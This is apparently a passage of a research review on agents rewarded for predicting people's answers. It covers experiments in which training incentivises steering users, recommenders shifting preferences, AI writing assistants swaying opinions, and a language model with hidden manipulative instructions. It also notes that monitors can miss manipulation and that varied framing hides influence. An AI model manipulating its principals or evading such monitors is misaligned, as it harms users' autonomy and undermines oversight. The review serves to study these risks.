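In the second test, an agent's reward depends on its current and previous actions. The rewards follow the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but here the agent's previous action takes the place of the other player's. The two available actions are easier to think of as investing and not investing.

| Previous action | Reward for not investing now | Reward for investing now |
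|---|---|---|
| Did not invest | −½ | −1 |
| Invested | ½ | 0 |

Investing lowers an agent's reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. Changing a person's habits is similar, because it takes effort today and makes later answers easier to predict. An agent that always invests averages a reward of 0, and one that never does averages −½. But Krueger and colleagues set the weight on later rewards to zero, so the agents should never invest.

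Agents that learned by a simple trial-and-error method almost never invested. When population-based training was added, many did. This sometimes happened even when the agents were ranked after every step, so the ranking could not favour a longer view. Krueger and colleagues suggested two causes and tested each separately.

One cause is that the outer method optimises over a longer period than the learner inside it. When an outer method that maximised total reward over an interval replaced population-based training, agents invested only if the interval was longer than one step.

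The other cause is that an agent's present actions correlate with its past ones. An agent that stops investing earns ½ once and rises to the top of the ranking. It then earns −½ at every step, while agents that keep investing earn 0, so it falls to the bottom. Ranking by present reward can therefore favour agents that invested in the past, provided they are still investing.

The same correlation can mislead a single agent. The version of Q-learning that Krueger and colleagues used keeps an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. If each action followed investing and not investing equally often, not investing would average 0 and investing −½. But when an agent usually invests, most of its investments follow another investment and earn a reward of 0. In 10 of 30 runs, the two averages settled close together, at about −0.07, and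 the agent went on investing most of the time. This persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. The agents in these runs started with one artificial memory of a bad result from not investing. Without it, every agent learned not to invest.

These results weaken the case for myopia as a safeguard. Proofs that a myopic agent has no reason to influence later steps are about its objective, and the objective in these runs gave later rewards no weight. Once an assistant has made its principal predictable, high scores accompany whatever it is doing, and a training method that learns from average scores may still reinforce the steering.

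### Moving learners between environments

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping, which separates a learner from the consequences of its earlier actions. They run several copies of the environment and move each learner to a different copy at every step. If a learner invests, the benefit goes to the next learner to arrive in that copy. If there are more copies than steps between rankings, no learner returns before the next ranking to a copy it has influenced.

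In both tests this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. With only ten learners and a ranking at every step, agents still invested up to 20% of the time. All the Q-learning runs passed.

A developer could apply the same idea to an agreement score by rotating versions of an assistant among principals, so that no version benefits from habits it has instilled in a principal. An assistant could still steer the answer its prediction is about to be scored against, because it would gain from doing so before it was rotated. Rotation would also prevent the assistant from learning one person's wishes over time, which is the harmless way to predict her answers better.

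### A recommender rewarded for accuracy

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network predicts which article a user will click and is rewarded for accuracy during training. The recommender puts one article in the top position, which always increases users' interest in that kind of article. Their loyalty to the service rises or falls with how much the article interests them, so types of user who keep seeing articles they dislike visit less often.

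Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did. It also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. A single type of user typically made up almost the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

A better learner might change its users more just because its recommendations are more effective, so Krueger and colleagues compared recommenders at the same level of accuracy. Population-based training was associated with larger changes in both users' interests and the mix of users when accuracy was above 60%, but with smaller changes when it was below. They infer that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. If so, a test on a weak system could miss behaviour that appears once the system improves.

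The change in the mix of users shows that a system with many users can raise its accuracy without altering any person's answers. Suppose half of an agent's users are like the undecided travellers in the earlier example, with an expected score of −1 bit a trip, and half are like the settled ones, with −0.286. The agent's average expected score is then −0.643. If the undecided half leave, the average rises to −0.286, although nobody has changed their mind. An agent that serves a committee could get the same result by consulting only the members whose answers it can predict.

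Krueger and colleagues built the users' responses into the simulation, so the experiment doesn't measure how strongly real readers react. The results also hold only if the user types start out about equally common and the mix of users changes faster than their interests do. The experiment does show that changing the training method can increase the shift even when the score and the users' responses stay the same.

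Context swapping had no clear effect on the rate or extent of the shift under population-based training, and it mainly hampered learning under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable for this task because the copies of the audience become different over time, so the best recommendation for one may be wrong for another. People differ in the same way, which is a reason to doubt that context swapping would work well for assistants.

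### Training manipulation out of a forecaster

The networks in Hudson's toy setting, described earlier, also earned reward for accuracy, including any accuracy they gained by influencing the principal's choice. A separate, randomly built network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated principal with fixed, random preferences usually chose the option that looked best given the forecasts.

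Without zero-sum scoring, the networks' accuracy over all the options rose at first and then dropped sharply, when the principal's benefit levelled off. Hudson explains that the problem reinforces itself. The worse the forecast for an option is, the more the network gains by ensuring the principal does not take that option. The network then also loses by correcting the forecast if the correction would make her more likely to take the option.

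With zero-sum scoring, accuracy rose throughout, both on the chosen option and overall, and the principal's benefit kept growing. Hudson tried two versions. In the exact version, the network competes against a frozen copy of its own forecast. The other version uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, to produce two slightly different forecasts that compete with each other.

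The training signal shows why the exact version works. For each option, the change in a forecaster's expected reward is

change in P(option) × (own score − rival's score) + P(option) × change in own score

The first term rewards influence over the principal's choice. When the rival makes the same forecast, the difference in scores is zero, so this term is also zero and only the reward for accuracy remains.

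A second experiment started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the principal's choice. Hudson compared the two zero-sum versions with a third treatment, which removed the effect of forecasts on that choice from the training signal and so resembled training on historical data. All three reduced the manipulation. The exact version performed much like the third treatment, as expected from the formula. The dropout version reduced manipulation faster and further than the other two and gave the principal a greater benefit, but its advantage was statistically significant only over the third treatment.

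Hudson suspects that small disagreements between the forecasters help because the more accurate one gains if the principal takes the option they disagree on, which exposes the other's error. The influence term is no longer zero in this version, so a forecaster again has an incentive to affect the choice. That incentive made an inflated forecast worthwhile in the earlier example of unequal knowledge, but in this experiment it improved accuracy, perhaps because both forecasts came from the same network and differed only by chance.

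According to the paper's abstract, zero-sum training can eliminate learned manipulation, but the results only show that it decreases. Hudson found no major differences after changing the scoring rule, adding more forecasters or first training the networks on historical data. The last of these checks suggests that learning to forecast honestly first does not prevent a network from learning to manipulate once its training begins to reward influence.

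### A recommender rewarded for engagement

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated a recommender that earned reward for engagement. They designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences choose less randomly and engage more as a result. The recommender therefore gains from predictable users even though it earns nothing for predictions, which makes it a useful comparison with an agent rewarded through an agreement score.

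Each user's preference and each item of content is a direction on a circle. Engagement is highest when the two directions match. A user tends to pick items close to her preference, and a number β sets how consistently she does so. β is 1 for preferences near 80 degrees and 4 for those near 270 degrees.

If users choose from an even spread of content, average engagement is 0.446 per choice at β = 1 and 0.864 at β = 4. With the circle divided into 36 directions, as in the simulation, the entropy of a choice falls from 4.87 to 3.69 bits. An agent rewarded by the logarithmic score would gain 1.18 bits per choice by moving a user from the region where β = 1 to the region where β = 4. In this setting, rewarding either engagement or agreement gives the agent an incentive to move users in that direction.

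The simulated users' preferences start near 130 degrees. The users expect coming content to resemble what they have just seen, and they drift towards preferences that they expect it to satisfy. When a recommender shows content at random, most users drift to around 80 degrees. A recommender trained with a long horizon instead concentrates users in the other region, and a myopic recommender has the same effect much more weakly.

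Carroll and colleagues added two terms to the reward to limit such shifts. One scores each choice by the user's initial preferences, and the other scores it by the preferences she would have developed with random content. The table gives total scores per user under each standard.

| Recommender | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Preferences after random content | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
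| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with the extra terms | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, with the extra terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

(Rounding explains small differences in the sums.)

The long-horizon recommender earned the most engagement by showing users content to which they would earlier have given a slightly negative value. With the extra terms, users' preferences stayed much closer both to where they started and to how they would have drifted naturally. Engagement fell by 30%, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slightly lower but which a company might well notice. The rise in the sum is weaker evidence than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum. The simulated users' preferences are better evidence, since their distribution visibly moved back.

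These scores come from a recommender that trained on the simulated users, with full knowledge of how their preferences change. Real designers would have to estimate how preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues also fitted a model to records of 7,500 simulated users' choices and used it in place of the users for training. A penalised recommender trained this way still reached a sum of 15.52 when they tested it on the simulated users, compared with 3.36 for one without the extra terms.

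The model was less reliable for measuring harm. Its estimate for the penalised recommender was close, but it put the sum for the unpenalised one at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. An auditor relying on such a model could have told which recommender was worse, but not by how much. The method also requires the designer to assume how people's preferences determine their choices, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a recommender will not act on the incentive in every real setting.

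### Robots that influence people to learn more from them

*Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier robot arms that play air hockey and learn to block shots in ways that lead the opponent to aim the next shot where it is easier to stop. The robots benefit from shots that are easy to block, which may or may not be predictable.

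An agent can also influence a person in ways that make her behaviour more informative about her goals. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, designed a robot that looks for situations where people with different goals would act differently. In one example, a person and a robot have gathered ingredients that would suit either a salad or a stew. The robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients but adds nothing to the pan or the bowl. When the person then puts the kale into one of them, the robot learns which dish she is making.

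Suppose both dishes are equally likely and, without the robot's intervention, the person would have fetched the same ingredient next whichever dish she wanted. The robot could then have predicted her action with certainty, for a logarithmic score of 0, but would have learned nothing about her goal. After the intervention, her action provides 1 bit of information about her goal, and the robot's best expected score is −1. An agreement score would therefore reward the robot for delaying the point at which her actions reveal her goal.

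The robot does restrict the person's choices, because it carries out the steps common to many recipes, which leaves her mainly with steps specific to one. Narrowing someone's choices usually reduces the information in an answer, as in the case with four options. Here it increases the information, because it removes actions she would have taken whatever her goal.

Ghose and colleagues tested this in a simulated kitchen with 30 recipes that took 18.7 steps on average. Their robot chose actions by weighing the information it expected to gain against the risk of doing something useless for the recipe. The robot and the simulated person needed 0.70 extra steps on average. They needed 11.0 extra steps when the robot updated its beliefs from the person's actions without trying to make those actions more revealing, and 7.02 when it sought the largest change in its own beliefs.

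This last result suggests that rewarding a robot for gaining information can lead it to take actions that make it more certain without making it right. In a trial with a physical robot, the person was making a kale and tomato smoothie, and the robot that sought changes in its beliefs fetched an onion. Bıyık and colleagues partly avoid this problem by subtracting a penalty for each question from the question's value. Ghose and colleagues' robot avoids it by preferring actions that would suit many goals.

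The simulated people followed fixed recipes and never changed their goals, so the experiment could not show whether the robot's help might change what a person wants. In the physical kitchen trials, a researcher played the person. The robot had a complete list of possible goals and could not have discovered a goal outside it.

A person does not always benefit when a robot learns more about them. Ghose and colleagues used the same method for a game of hide-and-seek in which a robot tries to work out a hider's plan. The robot shows itself to drive the hider towards a spot where different plans lead in different directions, then keeps out of sight and watches which way the hider goes. When a researcher controlled the hider, the robot won after 27 steps on average, 24 and 39 fewer than with two simpler strategies. The hider lost sooner because its movements revealed more about its plan.

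### Whether influence lasts

People may learn to resist an agent's influence. Sagheb and colleagues tested this with a simulated self-driving car that earned reward for slowing a human driver down without a collision. Drivers met the car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. They earned points for making progress and could see their score.

Among 45 online participants, more overtook the car or went ahead of it at the end than at the beginning, except at the roundabout, where few had given way at the beginning. Ten people who drove with a steering wheel and pedals also made more progress by the end in all three settings. These ten had practised without the car until they reached expert scores, so the change was probably not due only to better driving.

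Sagheb and colleagues suggest that the car lost influence because drivers learned to anticipate it. They then varied the robot's behaviour to make it harder to predict, and a study with delivery drones over 25 encounters suggested that this preserves influence for longer. An assistant could similarly vary how it frames its questions, which would also make the pattern harder for its principal to notice.

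When drivers resist by learning to overtake, a car rewarded for slowing them down earns less. If the car were instead rewarded with an agreement score for predicting what drivers do, it would earn more if they always overtook, because a driver who always resists is as predictable as one who always gives way. The drivers could also see from their own score how much they lost by giving way, whereas a person who leaves a preset option in place may never find out what she would otherwise have chosen.

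## Experiments on people who see a machine's prediction of them

An agent gains from influencing its principal's answers only if the influence makes those answers easier to predict. Experiments usually measure whether answers change, which doesn't show that they became more predictable, because opinions can shift a lot and stay just as varied. Much of the evidence comes from writing tools that predict what a person will write next and show her the prediction before she writes it.

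### Words offered by a keyboard

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, asked 109 people to caption twelve photographs each on a touchscreen keyboard. For four captions the keyboard always showed the three words its language model rated most likely to come next, for four it showed none, and for four it showed them only when the model was fairly confident. The researchers called a word predictable if it was among the model's three guesses before the writer typed its first letter, whether or not the keyboard showed those guesses. This let them judge all the captions by the same standard.

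Captions contained an average of 6.7 unpredictable words without suggestions and 5.5 when suggestions were always visible, a difference of 1.14 words (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.60). The share of predictable words rose from 55% to 61%, so an agent scored on whether the next word was among its guesses would have gained six percentage points just by showing those guesses to the writer.

Some of what disappeared was typing errors. Of the 124 captions with uncorrected errors, 73 came from the keyboard without suggestions and only 24 from the one that always showed them. But writers also used about 0.3 fewer adjectives per caption with suggestions, and nearly half of the missing ones were colour words. Arnold and colleagues suspect that suggestions sometimes lead people to skip a word. Someone about to write "green tennis court" might see "tennis" on the screen, tap it, and leave out "green".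 The researchers looked at adjectives only after seeing the data, so this finding is tentative.

Participants preferred the keyboard that constantly showed suggestions, even though it made their writing less detailed. When asked which keyboard helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, they chose this one 206 times out of 327 and the one without suggestions 20 times. A developer who relied on users' satisfaction would not have noticed that their writing had become less detailed.

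Arnold and colleagues don't claim that commercial keyboards have effects of this size, and they doubt that results from one-sentence captions carry over to argument or persuasion. In a doctoral dissertation, Arnold (2020) reports that suggesting whole phrases made writing more predictable than suggesting single words did, and that suggesting phrases with a positive slant led people to write more positive text.

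In *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2026), 414 people wrote short stories, either unaided or with single-word suggestions. Within each aided story, the suggestions either all fitted stereotypes about gender and sexuality, for instance by making a president a man, or all went against them, for instance by making a president a woman. In some scenarios, suggestions that went against a stereotype significantly increased the number of stories that did so. But writers overrode these suggestions much more often than stereotypical ones, and stories that went against the stereotype did not outnumber those that followed it in any scenario.

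An agent rewarded for agreement would do better to suggest the stereotype, because fewer people would reject it. Baumler and Daumé warn that paid participants have less reason than ordinary writers to make sure a text says what they mean, so experiments with longer suggestions may overstate how much the suggestions influence writers.

### Opinions offered while people write

Longer suggestions can argue for a position. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to reply to a mock online post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote alone, while the others had an assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. People with the assistant were more likely to argue for its side, and their opinions afterwards also leaned that way. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI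 help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants did not notice the assistant's bias, and it swayed people again when the researchers repeated the experiment with another topic.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, which involved 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. As they typed, one group saw suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing, and could accept each with a single key. Their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list beforehand had a weaker effect. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions, so a record of accepted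 text would miss part of the influence.

For the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved towards the position it favoured, while those of people who wrote alone did not move. Warning some participants about the bias beforehand, or explaining it to others immediately afterwards, did not reduce the shift. Unlike the drivers who learned to resist a robot car, writers have no score that shows them what they lose by giving way. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so it is unknown whether the new opinions last.

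A shift of half a point does not in itself make answers easier to predict. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point, and people answer yes if their opinion is above 3, the midpoint of the scale. The table shows what happens if everybody moves up by half a point. All the figures except the size of the shift are invented.

| Average opinion at first | Share answering yes, before and after | Change in the entropy of the answer (bits) |
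|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 31% → 50% | +0.109 |
| 3.0 | 50% → 69% | −0.109 |
| 3.5 | 69% → 84% | −0.260 |

An agreement score would reward an agent for pushing a group further in the direction it already leans and penalise it for bringing the group back to an even split. The experiments show that a writing assistant can push people, but the researchers chose the direction, so the results don't show how much an agent could gain by choosing a direction that suits its forecasts.

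Interviews give some idea of how the influence works. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) replayed writing sessions to 19 people who had just written about social media with an opinionated assistant. The assistant's suggestions appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writers had worked out what to say next. The writers then spent their effort judging and extending the suggestions instead of finding ideas of their own. This is a mild form of pre-empting, and the writers did not feel they had lost control, because they could always edit the text.

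The same researchers analysed logs of 1,291 sessions. The topics in the suggestions a person saw strongly predicted the topics in her essay, even after the analysis allowed for text she had accepted directly. However, the suggestions depended on what she had already typed, so part of this link may reflect accurate predictions of what she was going to write anyway. *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (Bhat, Agashe and colleagues, 2022), a smaller study of 14 amateur film reviewers, found that writers borrowed parts even of suggestions they disagreed with, an influence that a count of exact matches would also miss.

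A writer contributes little information when she accepts a long suggestion, and the amount can be measured in bits. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (Arnold and Kim, 2025) proposes dividing the entropy of a system's output by the entropy of the user's input. A decision to accept or reject a phrase contributes at most 1 bit. The caption model in the keyboard experiment had about 4 bits of uncertainty per word, and at that rate a 24-word phrase contains about 97 bits. Someone who reads the essay as a statement of the writer's views may attribute all 97 bits to her.

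AI writing assistance can also make a person's opinions look firmer than they are. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), whose main study involved 1,501 writers, found that AI assistance made writers seem more extreme in their political opinions and less open to changing their views. Writers were less willing to accept these two distortions than any of the others observed. If an agent drafts its principal's reply and then counts the draft as her answer, the answer may look firmer than her opinion is.

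### Seeing the machine's answer after giving one's own

A designer could prevent the agent from pre-empting the principal by asking her to answer before she sees any prediction, but she may still change her mind after seeing it. In an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad. They then saw the answer of an AI system with a built-in bias and could revise their own. They changed their answer in 32.7% of the trials where the system disagreed with them, and in 0.3% of those where it agreed.

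At those rates, an agent in the earlier two-option case could raise its match rate from 56% to 70% by showing people its forecast of A and scoring itself on their revised answers. This would reduce the entropy of the answer by 0.11 bits, much less than the 0.703-bit reduction from steering 95% of people to A, but showing a forecast takes almost no effort.

The comparison is loose because the system gave its own judgement of the faces and made no prediction about the person. She might sensibly defer to it on a question with a right answer, but she knows more than the machine about what she wants. Scoring the agent on her first answer would remove its gain from displaying the forecast, but only for that question. The paper also reports that working with the biased system increased people's own bias, so seeing a forecast on one question may influence her first answer to a later one.

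### Believing that a machine has made a prediction

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado tested whether people choose differently merely because they believe an AI system has predicted their choice. They adapted Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A contains $1, and Box B contains either $3 or nothing. A participant can take Box B alone or both boxes. The researchers tell her that an AI system has already predicted her choice, and that Box B contains $3 only if the system predicted she would take it alone. She learns the prediction only after choosing.

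| Prediction | Takes Box B alone | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Box B alone | $3 | $4 |
| Both boxes | $0 | $1 |

Taking both boxes pays $1 more whatever the prediction was. Someone might still take only Box B if she treats her choice as evidence of what the system predicted, since a good predictor would have foreseen that choice and filled the box. If the prediction is right with probability p, she would expect 3p dollars from taking only Box B and 4 − 3p dollars from taking both, so taking only Box B looks better to her only if p is above two-thirds.

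The first two studies used real money and compared the AI system with a device that filled Box B at random. A third study used three hypothetical stories. In one, a company offers a job only to candidates it predicts will not interview elsewhere, and the participant decides whether to turn down another interview. The last column of the table is calculated from the published shares.

| Study | Source of the prediction | Gave up the sure benefit | Entropy of the choice (bits) |
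|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (200 people) | None, random wheel | 26.0% | 0.83 |
| 1 | AI system | 41.0% | 0.98 |
| 2 (601 people) | None, random generator | 15.3% | 0.62 |
| 2 | AI system | 45.0% | 0.99 |
| 2 | AI system, after a chat with it | 42.0% | 0.98 |
| 3 (303 people, stories) | None | 10.6% | 0.49 |
| 3 | AI system | 26.7% | 0.84 |
| 3 | Human expert | 36.6% | 0.95 |

Across the first two studies, mentioning an AI prediction multiplied the odds that participants gave up the dollar by 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Chatting with a chatbot made no significant difference, although the researchers had instructed it to ask personal questions for eight turns and then claim to know what the participant would do. A human expert had a somewhat larger effect than the AI system, so the effect is not limited to machines.

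In the third study, the comparison with the control stories, which had no prediction, is weaker than it looks. Nothing in those stories linked a participant's choice to her chance of the larger benefit, so she had no reason to turn down the second interview. This does not affect the comparison between the stories with the AI system and those with the expert, which differed only in who made the prediction.

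People in these experiments moved towards the choice that would have paid best if a good predictor had foreseen it. This does not show that people move towards a named answer, because they did not know the prediction when they chose, and no system had predicted anything. As a group, they also became harder to predict (last column). If an agent had been scored on agreement and knew nothing about the individuals, telling them that it was forecasting would have lost it 0.37 bits per choice in the second study.

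The reason they gave up the dollar is less clear. In the second study, participants estimated the system's accuracy at about 62% on average, which is better than chance but below the two-thirds that would favour taking one box. Those who took one box did not rate the accuracy significantly higher than those who took both did. Naito and Shirado suggest that the two groups differed in how closely they tied their final choice to the one they expected to make.

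A fourth study came closer to a known prediction. It had 201 people choose five times and told them after each round what the system had predicted. The system always predicted Box B alone for one group and both boxes for the other. As mentioned earlier, overall accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, which the researchers describe as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

A simpler explanation is that people learned from the payoffs. Accuracy rose significantly only in the group for which the system always predicted both boxes. Box B was always empty for these people, so they could discover that taking it alone paid nothing. In the other group, the share who took one box did not change significantly. Even in the final round, only 69% of the first group took both boxes, compared with 85% of those in the second study who thought a random generator had filled the box. An agent scored on matches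 would have done better to predict "both boxes" without revealing its prediction.

### Advice with a hidden aim

Conversations about everyday decisions are closer to the way an agent consults its principal. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each picked a question, such as whether to start investing, and discussed it with the language model GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some conversations the model had hidden instructions to steer the person towards something harmful, such as unnecessary spending or emotional reliance on AI. In others the hidden instructions were benign, or there were none. Some versions of the model also received a profile of the participant. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

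The ratings moved by 3.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 22 and a median near zero. The average covers every kind of conversation, so it does not measure the effect of the hidden aim. Some of the spread is presumably unrelated to the conversations, since people who rate the same statement twice rarely give exactly the same number.

Shen and colleagues then gave four language models the transcripts and the first ratings and asked them to predict the second. The correlation between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. The best model, GPT-4o, accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Its root-mean-square error was 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change for everybody. Demographic details and personality scores made no consistent difference.

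According to the paper's abstract, the models underestimate how far beliefs move, but the detailed results are mixed. Without the personal details, GPT-4o predicted an average change of 2.0 points, Gemini 2.0 Flash 5.5, and Llama 3.1 70B 6.1. None of the four models is a current frontier model, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results suggest that a forecaster remains very uncertain even when it has read the whole conversation and knows something about the person, and that an agent could gain by removing that uncertainty.

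It is unclear whether steering makes changes in people's beliefs easier to predict. GPT-4o's forecasts correlated best with actual changes, at 0.54, when the adviser had a harmful aim and knew the person's profile. When the adviser knew the profile but had a benign aim, the four models' correlations were only 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that overt persuasion makes the change easier to foresee. But for three of the four models, the size of the errors did not differ significantly between conditions, so this is only weak evidence that steered beliefs are more predictable.

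The researchers also had GPT-4o score the conversations in the dataset with prompts from four earlier frameworks for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly correlated with the size of the change in belief (0.137). A monitor that looks for manipulative language could therefore miss a conversation that changed someone's answer. Comparing the answers with those of people who have not talked to the agent, as suggested earlier, measures the change directly.

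### Choosing the questions

An assistant can influence a decision through the questions it asks, before it suggests anything. In an article for Bocconi University, the economist Martino Banchio describes an assistant that responds to a restaurant request by asking whether the person wants meat or fish, then what style and budget she prefers. Each question shapes the list of restaurants she sees, and she may never think about a feature the assistant doesn't mention.

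Banchio's research with colleagues at Stanford and Reddit concerns assistants whose interests may differ from the user's. For example, a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first persuades some diners, while others ignore the suggestion. Banchio concludes that an assistant that does not know the user's preferences should vary the order of its questions and recommendations. The article reports no experiment on people, so it does not measure how much the order affects their choices.

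The assistant in Banchio's argument may gain from a particular choice, such as the restaurant that has paid the most for advertising. An agreement score would instead lead it to favor questions whose answers it can predict. Suppose 90% of diners prefer meat to fish, and half want a quiet room. The answer about food has an entropy of 0.469 bits, and the answer about noise has an entropy of 1 bit. An assistant that could ask only one question would score 0.531 bits more by asking about food, although the answer about noise would give it more than twice as much information.

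People who ignore a suggestion keep their own words, but a principal who ignores a preset option gets the agent's answer. Arnold and colleagues' keyboard inserted a suggestion only when the writer tapped it, so its acceptance rates cannot replace the earlier assumption that 70% of people leave an unwanted default in place. The box experiment cannot replace that assumption either, because Naito and Shirado preselected neither option.

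### Systems that earned nothing for agreement

None of these experiments rewarded a system when a person's answer matched its forecast. People had built or instructed the systems to suggest likely words, argue for one side, pursue a hidden aim or give their own judgement, or had only pretended that the systems made predictions. The results therefore cannot show whether an agent trained on an agreement score would discover these influences, or how much stronger they would become if it did. An agent that learns which wording works on each person may have a larger effect than one slanted assistant given to everybody. It may also have a smaller effect, because an agent that can already predict most answers has less to gain from changing them.

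Such training would not need new equipment. Arnold and Kim point out that a writing tool's logs record which suggestions people accepted or passed over, and that developers could use these records for reward-based training. They propose the logs as a source of detailed feedback about what writers want, though they have tested their own designs only informally. If the tool earned a point for each accepted suggestion, its total would be an agreement score. But a writer may accept a phrase because she was about to write it or because the tool showed it to her, and the log looks the same in both cases. Approval rates in real products have the same ambiguity.

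To separate the two, researchers could train one assistant on accepted suggestions and another on text that people wrote with the suggestions hidden, then let both work with new users. Arnold and colleagues' measure of predictable words works for text written with or without suggestions. If the first assistant's users became more predictable than both the second's users and people who wrote unaided, the reward for acceptance would be the likely cause. The researchers would also need to find out what each writer meant to say before she saw a suggestion, to tell whether she had lost content or only noise.

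## What deployed systems show

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell claimed that social media feeds had already made people more predictable. A feed typically chooses items to maximise clicks, and Russell argued that it gets more clicks by changing users' preferences to make them easier to predict than by showing users what they like. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and blamed feeds for part of the rise in political extremism.

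A user who never clicks is perfectly predictable, which would benefit an agent rewarded for correct predictions but not a feed rewarded for clicks. Predictability helps the feed only by helping it choose what to show. Suppose the feed can show one item a day, on one of ten topics. A user who wants a random topic each day clicks 10% of the time, while a user who wants only politics clicks every day. Turning the first user into the second would multiply the feed's clicks by ten, and would also raise a score that measures how often predictions match the user's choices.

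The blog post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021) accepts that a sophisticated enough system would change users' preferences to make them more predictable, but doubts that systems at the time did. It argues that making people more predictable is hard, so noise would probably swamp any gain, as would the larger gain from showing people what they already like. It also distinguishes changing people's tastes from informing them. Someone who discovers a new video channel may reliably click on its next episode even though their tastes haven't changed.

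Training methods give another reason for doubt. Many recommenders learned from past records to predict only the next click, so training gave them no credit for later clicks that would come from changing a user's taste. This objection is weaker for reinforcement learning, which Facebook had tried for notifications by 2018. It is also weaker if a company tests several versions of a feed for weeks and keeps the one with the most clicks, much like the population-based training described earlier.

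### What field studies of recommenders measured

The large field experiments measured viewing, sales and variety, not predictability. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) examines how better recommendations affect the concentration of viewing on particular titles. It uses a 2025 test in which Netflix withheld new improvements to its recommendation system from a control group, while other users received each one on release.

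Concentration describes the whole audience, so it can't show whether individual viewers became more predictable. If one viewer always picks thrillers and another always picks comedies, their combined viewing splits evenly between the two genres. It also splits evenly if both pick at random. But each viewer's next choice has an entropy of 0 bits in the first case and 1 bit in the second.

The same design could test Russell's claim. Researchers could run one fixed forecasting model on both groups and compare its accuracy on titles people found by searching, since those choices depend less on what the homepage showed.

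*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), another study of Netflix, estimates that random suggestions would lower engagement by 16% and barely increase the overall diversity of viewing. Suggesting popular titles to everyone would lower engagement by 12% and greatly reduce diversity. These estimates give little sign that the system narrows viewing, though this study, too, did not measure how predictable individual viewers are.

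The study also estimates that showing a title to an average user triples the chance that she plays it, so a recommender's record of successful suggestions includes plays that it caused. Showing her the title raises engagement without making her more predictable. For example, if the chance of a play rises from 1% to 3%, the entropy of her decision rises from 0.081 to 0.194 bits, and a forecaster judged by the logarithmic score would do worse.

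*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a field study of individual customers. Two algorithms of a common type, which recommend what similar customers chose, led each customer to buy a wider range of products, but customers as a group bought more of the same things. Each person may therefore have become harder to predict from her own past purchases and easier to predict from other people's. Variety is only a rough guide to predictability, because someone who reads about sport on weekdays and cooking at weekends has varied habits but is easy to predict.

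*Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service* (2018) tracks the entropy of the news categories that interest readers of the Japanese service Nikkei. In its model of these readers, interests narrowed over time even without recommendations. Recommending articles similar to those a reader had already chosen narrowed them most, while recommending what similar readers chose slowed the narrowing. Comparing readers' interests only before and after recommendations would therefore overstate how much the recommender narrows them. The comparison between recommendation methods comes from the model, not from an experiment on readers.

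Other researchers measure predictability itself. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) reviews a method that uses entropy to estimate the highest accuracy any forecaster could reach. If a person's choice among N items has entropy H, the highest possible accuracy, Π, satisfies

H = h(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

where h(Π) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability Π. For a reader choosing among ten topics, an entropy of 2 bits limits accuracy to 66%, and a fall to 1.5 bits raises the limit to 77%.

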